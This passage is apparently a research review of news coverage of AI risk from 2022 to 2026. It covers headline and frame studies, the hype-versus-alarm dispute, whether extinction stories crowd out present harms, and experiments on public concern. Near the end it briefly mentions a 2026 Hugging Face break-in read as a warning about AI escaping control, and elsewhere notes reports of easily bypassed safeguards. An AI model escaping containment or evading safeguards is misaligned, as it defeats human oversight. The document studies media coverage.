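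However, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) found a similar result with a different method. For *An Alien in the Newsroom*, they collected headlines from the Muck Rack media database for ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany over the same twelve months. They found 273 headlines about AI before the launch and 1,409 after it, a little over five times as many. The number rose every month until May 2023. In Britain, Roe and Perkins counted 38 headlines in January 2023 and 195 in May.

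All these comparisons start from a fairly quiet period. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. Coverage peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023. The increase would look smaller if it were measured from 2019 instead of the summer of 2022.

### How software labelled the sentences

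To find out how reporters wrote about AI, Ryazanov and colleagues ran the 49,120 sentences that mentioned it through a program called LOME, which labels the types of situation each sentence describes using a dictionary called FrameNet. Linguists call these types of situation frames, but they are much narrower than Entman's frames, which concern how a whole story presents a problem.

One sentence in the sample was "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" LOME picks out the word "warning" and labels the situation as a Warning. In FrameNet, a warning has roles such as speaker and topic, so LOME marks "artists" as the speaker and "against using AI-generated images" as the topic. A sentence can get several labels if it describes several situations, and LOME produced 420,155 labels in total.

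These labels are more informative than the usual scores for positive and negative language. A score might show only that the sentence about artists is negative, whereas the labels show who is giving a warning and about what. But they do not show whether the reporter agrees, and a sentence about experts dismissing warnings would probably get the same label. The program also processed each sentence separately and missed any that referred to AI only as "it".

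### More danger and more warnings

The researchers chose 19 labels that concern danger, including attacks, weapons, theft and risk. The share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7 percent before ChatGPT's launch to 44.8 percent after it. Some of this increase may have come from articles having more sentences about AI, and so more chances to mention danger. But danger labels also grew as a share of all labels, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent, and article length can't explain that.

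Warnings changed the most, tripling as a share of all labels. They account for about a third of the overall growth in danger language, but made up only about one label in 440 after ChatGPT's launch.

Two coders then read 200 danger sentences from each half of the year and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, was helping against it, or was neither. The share of sentences in which AI was the source rose from 35 to 64 percent according to one coder and from 31 to 67.5 percent according to the other. The share about broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent according to one coder and from 16 to 30.5 percent according to the other. The rest of the increase came mainly from sentences about particular misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams.

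Ryazanov and colleagues concluded that coverage had become much more alarmist. "Alarmist" implies exaggeration, which a count of sentences cannot establish. Students had begun to cheat with ChatGPT, and an accurate report about them would raise the count as much as an inaccurate one. The unspecified threats are better evidence of alarmism, because readers cannot judge a danger that nobody describes. But the coders read single sentences, so they may have missed details given in the next one.

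It is also unclear how much of the change was due to fear of superhuman machines. About 1.9 percent of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, and this share was nearly the same before and after the launch. The number of such articles still rose from 15 to 100 because coverage of AI grew so much, so a regular reader of the news was more likely to come across the idea. The researchers counted only articles that used the term, so their figures would leave out an article about extinction that didn't use it.

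The timing makes it hard to say what caused the rise in warnings. The second half of the sample ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the 22-word statement on extinction. Reporters could hardly cover these events without mentioning warnings about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues compare the two six-month periods only as wholes, so they do not show whether warnings became common in December or only in the spring.

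They acknowledge that their method cannot establish causes, but they also write that their clearest trends are almost certainly due to ChatGPT. That is reasonable for the number of articles, which began to climb around the launch, but less convincing for language about danger. Weekly counts of warnings would help identify the cause, but not conclusively, since the success of ChatGPT may also have prompted some of the researchers' warnings.

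### Describing AI as if it were a person

Critics, including some who spoke to Columbia Journalism Review, complained that reporters were making chatbots sound human, so Ryazanov and colleagues counted the sentences that described AI as thinking or speaking. Surprisingly, the share of such sentences fell from 3.22 percent before ChatGPT's launch to 2.33 percent after it.

The decline happened partly because an earlier fashion ended. New image generators had appeared in the summer of 2022, and news sites published many articles about what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. More than a fifth of the sentences from the first six months that described AI in human terms came from such articles. After ChatGPT launched, these articles became less common, while phrases such as "AI said" became more common.

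The count also missed a good deal because it included only sentences that put the word "AI" in a human role. It excluded sentences such as "ChatGPT said", although the researchers found that ChatGPT's usual roles involved communication, and it excluded uses of "he" or "she" for a chatbot. The two coders agreed on only about 60 to 65 percent of the sentences they coded for this count. The coder trained in computer science tended to see technical terms where the coder trained in social science saw human qualities.

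The decline may therefore be smaller than it looks, or may not have happened at all. However, the later *AI as We Describe It* (2025), which covers language models in public discussion of health, also reports a slight fall over time in human-like descriptions. The number of sentences containing such descriptions still grew, from 190 to 1,011 in Ryazanov and colleagues' sample.

### What the headlines said

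Roe and Perkins read only headlines, 671 of them, published by British news outlets between January and 30 May 2023. They put 37 percent under the theme "impending danger", more than under any other. Another 26 percent explained what AI was or announced a new product, 13 percent described something useful it could do, and 11 percent reported errors or misuse. The rest were mostly jokes and experiments, such as a reporter using ChatGPT as a secretary for a week.

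Roe and Perkins's theme of "impending danger" is broad. One of their three example headlines, "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", is about employment. The other two report warnings by Musk, who spoke of "annihilation", and Altman, who told US senators that AI could cause "significant harm". Roe and Perkins regard the coverage as often sensationalised, and they are right that a headline can make destruction seem imminent. But Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given the Senate that warning, so the alarm in the headline came partly from him.

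The danger theme was not clearly more common in tabloids than in other papers. It appeared in half of the Daily Star's headlines, 47 percent of the Times's, 32 percent of the Guardian's and 29 percent of the Daily Mail's, though the Star and Mail figures are each based on only a few dozen headlines. Roe and Perkins also found little difference between left-wing and right-wing papers, unlike Brennen in 2018. They had no headlines from before ChatGPT, so they could measure how common the danger theme was in early 2023 but not whether it had become more common.

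Sanguinetti and Palomo compared headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch. The share of negative headlines rose by 59 percent and the share of positive ones fell by 26 percent, but positive headlines were still more common. Both critics of alarmism and critics of hype could therefore cite the study accurately, the former for the rise in negative headlines and the latter for the larger share of positive ones.

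Besides positive and negative tone, Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure what they call AI anxiety, the impression that AI is an independent, alien force rather than something people make and control. Their index combines nine features of a headline, including whether AI is the subject of the verb, whether the headline uses the future tense and whether it is a question. The index fell by 7 percent in the five national newspapers but rose by 61 percent in the five regional ones. They suggest that papers with little experience of covering AI were less prepared for the sudden demand.

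The regional figure probably exaggerates the change. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish paper that covers AI mostly through local stories, had the lowest anxiety score of the ten papers. It supplied most of the regional headlines before the launch but only about a third afterwards, so the regional average would have risen even if no paper had changed its style. Scores still rose by between 16 and 59 percent at each of the four regional papers that the study scores separately. The index is also rough, since a question mark or a future tense may have nothing to do with anxiety.

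### The dispute over hype and alarm

The rise in warnings after ChatGPT's launch might have been a correction if the press had been promoting AI enthusiastically before it. In a 2026 study, Vicsek and colleagues tested whether three leading US newspapers had done so. The 208 articles they coded for tone date from July 2021 to June 2022, so the study describes only coverage from before the launch.

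They found little hype. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent. Benefits outweighed costs in 58 percent of Wall Street Journal articles but only 29 percent of Washington Post articles. Few articles used the language of revolutions and breakthroughs, and more reported that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Nine in ten were mainly about the present. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

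Tone also varied with whom reporters quoted. When every source had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent of articles were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent when no source did. The sources may not have caused this difference, because a reporter writing about a promising new product will naturally call the people who built it. University researchers could be as enthusiastic as companies when describing their own systems, which suggests that a source's stake in the product matters more than their employer.

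In 2022, executives were likely to offer good news about AI, and politicians were likely to criticize it. Ryazanov and colleagues found that executives, politicians and other leaders took up a larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT launched. After the heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, quoting an executive could make an article more frightening.

The disagreement is partly about what "hype" means. Vicsek and colleagues use the word for extravagantly positive expectations combined with growing coverage. They distinguish it from "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of what AI will be able to do with an emphasis on catastrophe. Someone who warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone is also claiming that the technology will be very powerful. Critics such as Gebru object to that claim about power, so they can call an article hype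 when others would call it alarmist.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a third view. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage between June 2020 and September 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. They found that reporters often wrote about struggles over AI between governments, companies, experts and citizens, rather than simply promoting it. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Their coverage shared what Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will certainly transform society although nobody knows how.

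Magalhães argues that this helped the big technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology altogether. He accepts that the companies can make AI hard to avoid, so a reporter who calls it inevitable may be making a realistic forecast. But his argument explains why some critics dislike enthusiastic and fearful stories equally, since both can leave readers thinking that their only choice is how to adapt.

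Judging whether AI coverage is alarmist also requires comparing it with other news, much of which is bad. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) makes such a comparison. Piper and Pearman collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state the moral of each article, as if it were a fable, and rate the article's tone. North American articles were the most likely to have a cautionary moral, and about 33 percent were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions.

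But 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects were also negative, so AI coverage was less negative than the rest of the news. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. They conclude that most of the difference reflects a general habit of North American journalism. The adjustment may go too far. An article can be negative because it warns about AI, and adjusting for its tone then removes some of the caution they were trying to measure. The comparison with other subjects avoids this problem, but those articles came from the same search for the term "AI" and are not a random sample of the news.

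Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what researchers count. An article about a company's new AI assistant might have a cheerful headline, several paragraphs on what the assistant can do, and one sentence in which a professor warns about fraud. Sanguinetti and Palomo would count it as positive because they use only the headline. Vicsek and colleagues would probably classify it as an article in which the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Ryazanov and colleagues would count it as containing danger language because one sentence is enough.

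Findings also depend on which outlets are studied. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) examined 22,230 articles from ten technology sites, including Wired and TechCrunch, and found that they were generally positive, though both positive and negative language had become more common since 2022. If that is true of the wider press, critics of hype and critics of alarm may each have noticed a real increase in what they criticize.

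Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, told Columbia Journalism Review in 2023 that coverage of a new technology is at first either utopian or apocalyptic, then settles after a few months into more careful reporting on its actual effects. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter who was also interviewed, attributed the extremes to shrinking newsrooms and the need for web traffic, which leave reporters little time for more careful work.

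### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

A few studies extend into 2025 and give some support to Simon's prediction that the extremes would fade. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classes 18.3 percent as positive and 5.1 percent as negative, which leaves about three-quarters neutral. The number of headlines peaked in October 2024 and January 2025 and had gradually fallen by mid-2025. Roe and Perkins found many danger headlines in early 2023, but the two studies used different outlets and methods, so the contrast does not prove that the press had calmed down.

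Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read 498 articles about AI in Danish companies published throughout 2025. They coded 47 percent as positive, 32 percent as neutral and 21 percent as negative, based on the headline and subheading. Trade publications were the most favourable. Stories about companies that made little or no use of AI were rare and often negative. Business news has long been the most positive part of AI coverage, so these results are weak evidence of how Danish reporters covered the risks of AI outside companies.

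Articles related to AI risk grew from 0.31 percent of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). The author was looking for risks that might affect share prices, so the category probably includes much more than loss of control. A newspaper can also publish more about risk without changing its overall tone, because it is publishing more about AI.

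No published content analysis appears to cover the summer and autumn of 2026 yet, so nobody seems to have measured how often reporters used the word "rogue" after the Hugging Face break-in, or whether the tone of AI news changed after Coxon's resignation.

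## Which risks the news covers, and whether extinction crowds out present harms

News articles about AI mentioned danger more often after ChatGPT's release, and the dangers ranged from phone calls using cloned voices to human extinction. Many people who work on present harms believe that stories about extinction draw attention away from bias, fraud and job losses. This claimed effect is called crowding out.

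Attention to extinction risk could crowd out present harms in several ways. Newspapers might publish fewer articles about biased algorithms, readers might worry less about them, or legislators and charities might spend their time and money elsewhere. Each possibility needs its own test, because readers may keep worrying about bias after their newspaper stops covering it.

### The argument that attention is finite

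*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which draws on interviews from before ChatGPT's release, reports a concern that stories about superintelligence, though important, may distract from the pressing issues of the day. One interviewee said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms became a public dispute after the 22-word statement on extinction. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, said that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. That month the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) recounts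 that the editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought it helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. In October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that treating hypothetical harms as more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

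Few people who made the claim explained how the effect would work. One exception was a July 2023 article in the magazine Noema by Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers. People who warn of extinction often say that society should deal with every AI risk at once. Richards and his co-authors replied that people and institutions have limited attention as well as limited money. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a subject that many are already discussing attracts more discussion.

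Some technology executives also criticized the focus on extinction. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, called the debate "an absurd use of our time", and Nick Clegg of Meta warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. Their criticism counts somewhat against the Nature editors' suggestion that extinction talk suits technology companies, though different companies may have different interests.

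Extinction stories may not crowd out coverage of AI's present harms, although news can displace other news. In Eisensee and Strömberg's study of disaster relief, disasters received less help when they coincided with the Olympic Games, which competed with them for coverage. But earthquakes and the Olympics are unrelated, whereas extinction and bias are both risks of AI, so a reporter assigned to cover one may go on to write about the other. Extinction stories may also replace stories about tax or football, which would not reduce coverage of present harms.

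Within days of Coxon's resignation in September 2026, critics were again arguing that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. By then, people from Senator Bernie Sanders to the singer Sheryl Crow had responded to his posts, according to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Lennard objected in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that a choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines". Marcus defended Coxon against false personal attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but thought that constant attention to the end of the world had made the situation worse.

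The Los Angeles Times column on AI and extinction made the same complaint about job losses and the environmental damage from data centres. But the column is also a small piece of evidence against crowding out, because extinction coverage prompted it and it then discussed present harms at some length. These included a US strike on a primary school in Iran. According to the column, the military had relied on AI to identify the school as a target.

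The columnist also considered why a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale warned of "existential risks to humanity". The company may have been distracting investors from its operating loss of more than $8 billion, boasting about its product, or merely being prudent. Prudence seems most likely, because companies that sell shares to the public have to list serious risks, and the same document disclosed the loss.

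Another version of the claim is that industry insiders crowd out critics. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator on AI. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complained that journalists assume the opposite. His example was an interview on the BBC's Newsnight in which Hinton called a 10 percent chance of extinction "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." If Ball is right, this crowding out can happen even in a programme that covers every kind of risk. Gebru, interviewed by Goodman (2026) for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, thought that existing laws could already hold the companies liable and that they wanted new rules they could shape.

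Other writers on the left disagreed. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* urged readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* observed that critics, mostly on the left, were reflexively dismissing the warnings. It expressed the same distrust of the industry, but said that distrust made the warnings too easy to dismiss.

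### How much of the news is about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that extinction took up a small part of news coverage of AI's dangers, which suggests that it had not pushed present harms out of the news.

The researchers searched a news database for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". They kept articles from national news outlets with a rating for political leaning, and were able to download 42,853 of them, from 27 countries. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a one-sentence summary of each negative effect of AI, actual or predicted, that the articles described. The model produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles and assigned each to one category. The researchers reported results for the six broad categories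 that the model recognised best.

| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles with a negative effect | Share of all 42,853 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election interference | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights | Privacy loss, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, hate speech | 8.3% | 3.2% |
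| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can describe several risks. The unrounded figure for existential risk is 7.24 percent of the articles that reported a negative effect of AI, or about 1,180 articles. That is 2.8 percent of all the AI articles collected, since most reported no negative effect. Societal risks appeared in about seven times as many articles as existential ones.

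Allaham and colleagues call existential risk a "small but not entirely insignificant part" of AI news. Critics could object that extinction appeared almost as often as the whole content safety category, which includes existing harms such as child abuse images and sexual deepfakes, and about four times as often as environmental damage. The figures end in October 2024, before data centres became a major political issue in the United States, so the environmental share has probably grown.

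The percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers could download only 26 percent of the articles they wanted because of paywalls, sign-up pages and missing pages. Subscription newspapers are probably under-represented, and they may differ from free sites in how much they cover extinction. US outlets supplied 43 percent of the articles, and none came from Latin America.

Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 summaries by hand to check GPT-4o's accuracy. They put 38 in the existential category. The model found about 36 of these but wrongly added about 12 others. If it made the same errors throughout, existential risk appeared in closer to 6 percent of the articles than 7 percent. The model was much worse at recognising summaries that described no negative effect. It identified only about five of 97 and put the rest into risk categories.

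The published instructions to the model define "existential threats" in terms of unequal access, fairness and transparency, apparently because someone copied the definition of a neighbouring category. The model still found nearly all the right cases, so it seems to have relied on the category's name.

Entman's objection to simple counts applies here too, because they give a magazine cover story about extinction the same weight as a report on a new phone that mentions extinction in its last sentence. People who remember mainly the cover stories may believe that the news covers extinction constantly.

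The study also combines nearly three years into one figure, so it can't show whether coverage of present harms fell when coverage of extinction rose. Even if their share fell, that wouldn't necessarily mean they got less coverage. Suppose a newspaper published 20 articles about AI's dangers in 2022, 10 of them about bias, and 100 in 2023, 30 of them about bias. The share about bias fell from 50 to 30 percent, but the number of articles about it tripled. AI coverage grew several times over after ChatGPT's release, so present harms could have lost much of their share and still received more coverage than before.

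Researchers could test directly whether extinction coverage crowds out present harms by comparing the weekly number of articles about bias, fraud and privacy before, during and after coverage of the May 2023 extinction statement. They could do the same for September 2026.

### Differences between countries and political leanings

Outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-biased mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles on AI's negative effects, compared with 6.8 percent for left-biased outlets. This gap is small, and both groups wrote about jobs and deception far more often. Left-biased outlets mentioned environmental damage more, in 2.4 percent of articles compared with 0.7 percent for right-biased outlets. Outlets rated least biased reported less on nearly every kind of risk.

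Existential risk was most common in European and Middle Eastern outlets, at about 9 percent, and least common in African ones. The figure was 23.1 percent in right-biased outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but they supplied very few articles, so a few stories could have accounted for it.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, then compared six countries over the same period, using 12,385 articles that reported negative effects. They used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. Extinction has no category of its own and falls under failures of AI systems, along with unreliable chatbot answers and decisions that nobody can explain. About 20 percent of US articles mentioned something in that category. Because the category covers more than extinction, comparing this figure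 with the 7.24 percent from the earlier study would overstate the coverage of extinction.

In articles from the United States and South Africa, the most common category of risk was socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes job losses and inequality. In Britain, Australia, India and Israel, it was deliberate misuse, such as fraud and disinformation. The largest difference between countries was in socioeconomic and environmental harm, which appeared in 44.6 percent of South African articles and 25.1 percent of Israeli ones.

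Some of these national differences may reflect differences between newsrooms. The Daily Maverick published 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the Jerusalem Post published 190 of the 266 Israeli ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East could explain why outlets in both countries wrote more about discrimination and toxic content. The editorial interests of these two newspapers could also explain it.

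In the American results, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets and 24.9 percent of articles from left-biased ones, although the left is better known for complaining about biased algorithms. Right-biased outlets reported that ChatGPT favoured left-wing views and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against non-white applicants, and on the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a facial recognition system matched her to a carjacking suspect. About a quarter of the right-biased articles came from NewsBusters, a site that aims to expose what it regards as liberal bias in the media, so the high figure partly reflects which sites the researchers could collect.

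The examples under system failures also differed. Right-biased outlets wrote about AI that might annihilate humankind, while left-biased outlets wrote about safeguards that users could easily get around. This agrees with the earlier finding that the right gave extinction slightly more space. However, the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the categories and did not count how often each kind appeared.

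### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to find out whether attention had moved away from present harms. The writer worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to people concerned with existential risk than to those concerned with present harms. The writer complained that both groups were making confident claims about distraction without looking at evidence.

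The most elaborate test used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. General excitement about AI makes people search for both extinction and bias, so the two may rise together even if one is taking attention from the other. The analysis therefore adjusted for general interest in AI and checked whether searches for a topic were unusually low when interest in existential risk was high. This adjustment gives the right answer only if nothing else affects both kinds of search.

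The test covered 14 topics, critics and organisations, and for ten of them the effect could easily have been zero. The clearest effects went in opposite directions. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.44), and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1.

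Searches for copyright are the only substantial sign of crowding out. They rose more than searches for anything else on the list in the months after spring 2023, but lawsuits may have driven the increase. The Authors Guild, for example, sued OpenAI in September 2023, nearly four months after the extinction statement. Interest in copyright and in extinction could therefore have peaked at different times without either affecting the other. The writer admitted that the calculation probably missed influences of this kind and called the evidence weak.

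The increase for Bender is also ambiguous. Reporters often quoted her in response to warnings about extinction, so people may have looked her up to learn why she disagreed. That would bring attention to her but not necessarily to the exploited workers and biased systems she wanted to discuss. The same doubt applies to Twitter, where Bender, Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who criticises exaggerated claims about AI, gained followers unusually fast during or soon after the wave of warnings.

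Grants are closer to what Buolamwini was worried about, and funding for her own organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, grew. The Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. The foundation's support for Gebru's DAIR Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so the August grant may have come too early to reflect the headlines from May.

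On policy, the writer found some support for the critics. At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said national governments and existing international processes were better suited to addressing present harms. But the US executive order issued a few days earlier covered bias, fraud and privacy, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

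Critics of present harms gained money and followers, but this evidence can't show whether they would have gained more if nobody had warned of extinction. The writer had the same problem with a parallel from environmental politics. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and in richer countries its share of deaths fell over three decades while concern about climate change grew. It might have fallen faster if campaigners had cared less about the climate.

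### What extinction headlines do to readers

A randomized experiment can provide this missing comparison, at least for readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people, recruited online and balanced for gender and ideology. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

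The researchers took real headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results. One group of participants read five items about existential risks, a second read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

Participants then rated statements about all three subjects, judging whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The first experiment relied on the question about capability. The researchers later decided that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in the other two experiments.

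As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If headlines about extinction distract readers from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
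|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

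Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is statistically convincing. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI in general. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is surprising given that existential harms include the end of humanity. Perhaps they doubted that the existential outcomes would be as bad as the headlines suggested, or perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to show the difference.

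The 0.42-point fall in the second experiment is the only hint of distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment. The third experiment had more participants and found a small, insignificant increase instead. Based on a calculation from its P values, a fall of more than about 0.2 points in any of the ten-point ratings is unlikely. Unlike the second experiment, however, the third had no British participants, and people rated every statement about present harms rather than one chosen at random. The earlier fall was probably due to chance, but it could reflect one of those differences.

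These experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of news coverage, because the researchers added stories about extinction without taking any others away. When an editor has room for only one AI story, a story about extinction could replace one about present harms, which readers would then never see. The ratings also let participants score both risks highly, while legislators have limited time for hearings and may have to choose between them.

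The participants were also members of the public who read five short items once. Their answers are weak evidence about editors, legislators or the people who run foundations, who matter here because Buolamwini's complaint was about resources and legislation. The study also didn't test the effect of weeks of heavy coverage like that of September 2026. Repetition might turn a small general increase in worry into a fixation on extinction, or it might make readers lose interest.

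### Whether a shift in attention would be a mistake

Even if better data showed that extinction stories took space from stories about bias, people would still disagree about whether that was bad. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy would consider the space wasted, while someone who thinks it has a 10 percent chance of happening within a decade would say the coverage was overdue. The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum eventually decided that arguing about distraction distracted from the real disagreement, which was about the size of the risks. People who agreed on that would have little left to argue about.

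Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote his article in reply to the Nature editorial. He started from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died.

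One of the two possible mistakes is often worse than the other. Hospital emergency departments accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse than examining a healthy patient. Price thinks the same applies to AI, so people who want to set extinction aside need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it. He suggested commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. He thought the editors of Nature lacked the expertise to set extinction aside with anywhere near that confidence.

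An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough catastrophe. Price replied that experts' estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on estimates like Hubinger's, which Vermeer regards as prophecies. Even if the estimates are sound, the rule implies only that someone should take extinction seriously. It doesn't determine how many articles, hearings or grants the subject deserves, and a few specialists might be enough.

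Price did not want present harms to be neglected either. He accepted that time and money are limited, but thought separate camps would use them inefficiently, since the same regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk and early decisions about a technology can limit later ones. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates his argument. It harmed the company, and many people also took it as a warning about losing control of AI. A law requiring companies to contain their agents during tests would address both concerns, and a reporter covering the break-in could write about both.

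## What coverage does to public concern

Evidence on whether news about AI risk worries the public comes from experiments and opinion polls. An experiment can isolate the effect of one news item, but researchers usually question people within minutes, so it provides little evidence of how long the effect lasts. Polls track people's concern in ordinary life, but things other than the news also change between surveys and may affect the results.

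People who have just read a warning about extinction express more concern about it, but Americans as a whole were no more concerned in April 2026 than in April 2023, after three years of such warnings.

### Before and after a news item

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing the public about it, tested seven real news items on 350 Americans. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants, and showed each item to 50 people. Before and after seeing the item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

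| Item | Rise in average estimated chance (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |
| TIME, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |

After seeing the Economist item, 52 percent of people also gave AI a more prominent place in their lists of possible causes. The figure was 48 percent for the CNN, CNBC and Yudkowsky items, and around 30 percent for the two Fox items.

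The Observatory wants people to worry about AI, which is a reason to treat its results with caution, but they don't seem to favor it. Its director, Otto Barten, co-wrote one of the TIME articles, and that article had one of the smallest effects on the estimated chance of extinction.

More seriously, the study had no untreated group. Someone who lists the most likely causes of extinction, watches a report about AI causing it, and then gets the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. Iyengar and colleagues made this harder to guess by placing their stories in ordinary-looking newscasts and waiting a day before asking again. The Observatory measured only short-term effects, so its participants may have returned to their earlier views within days.

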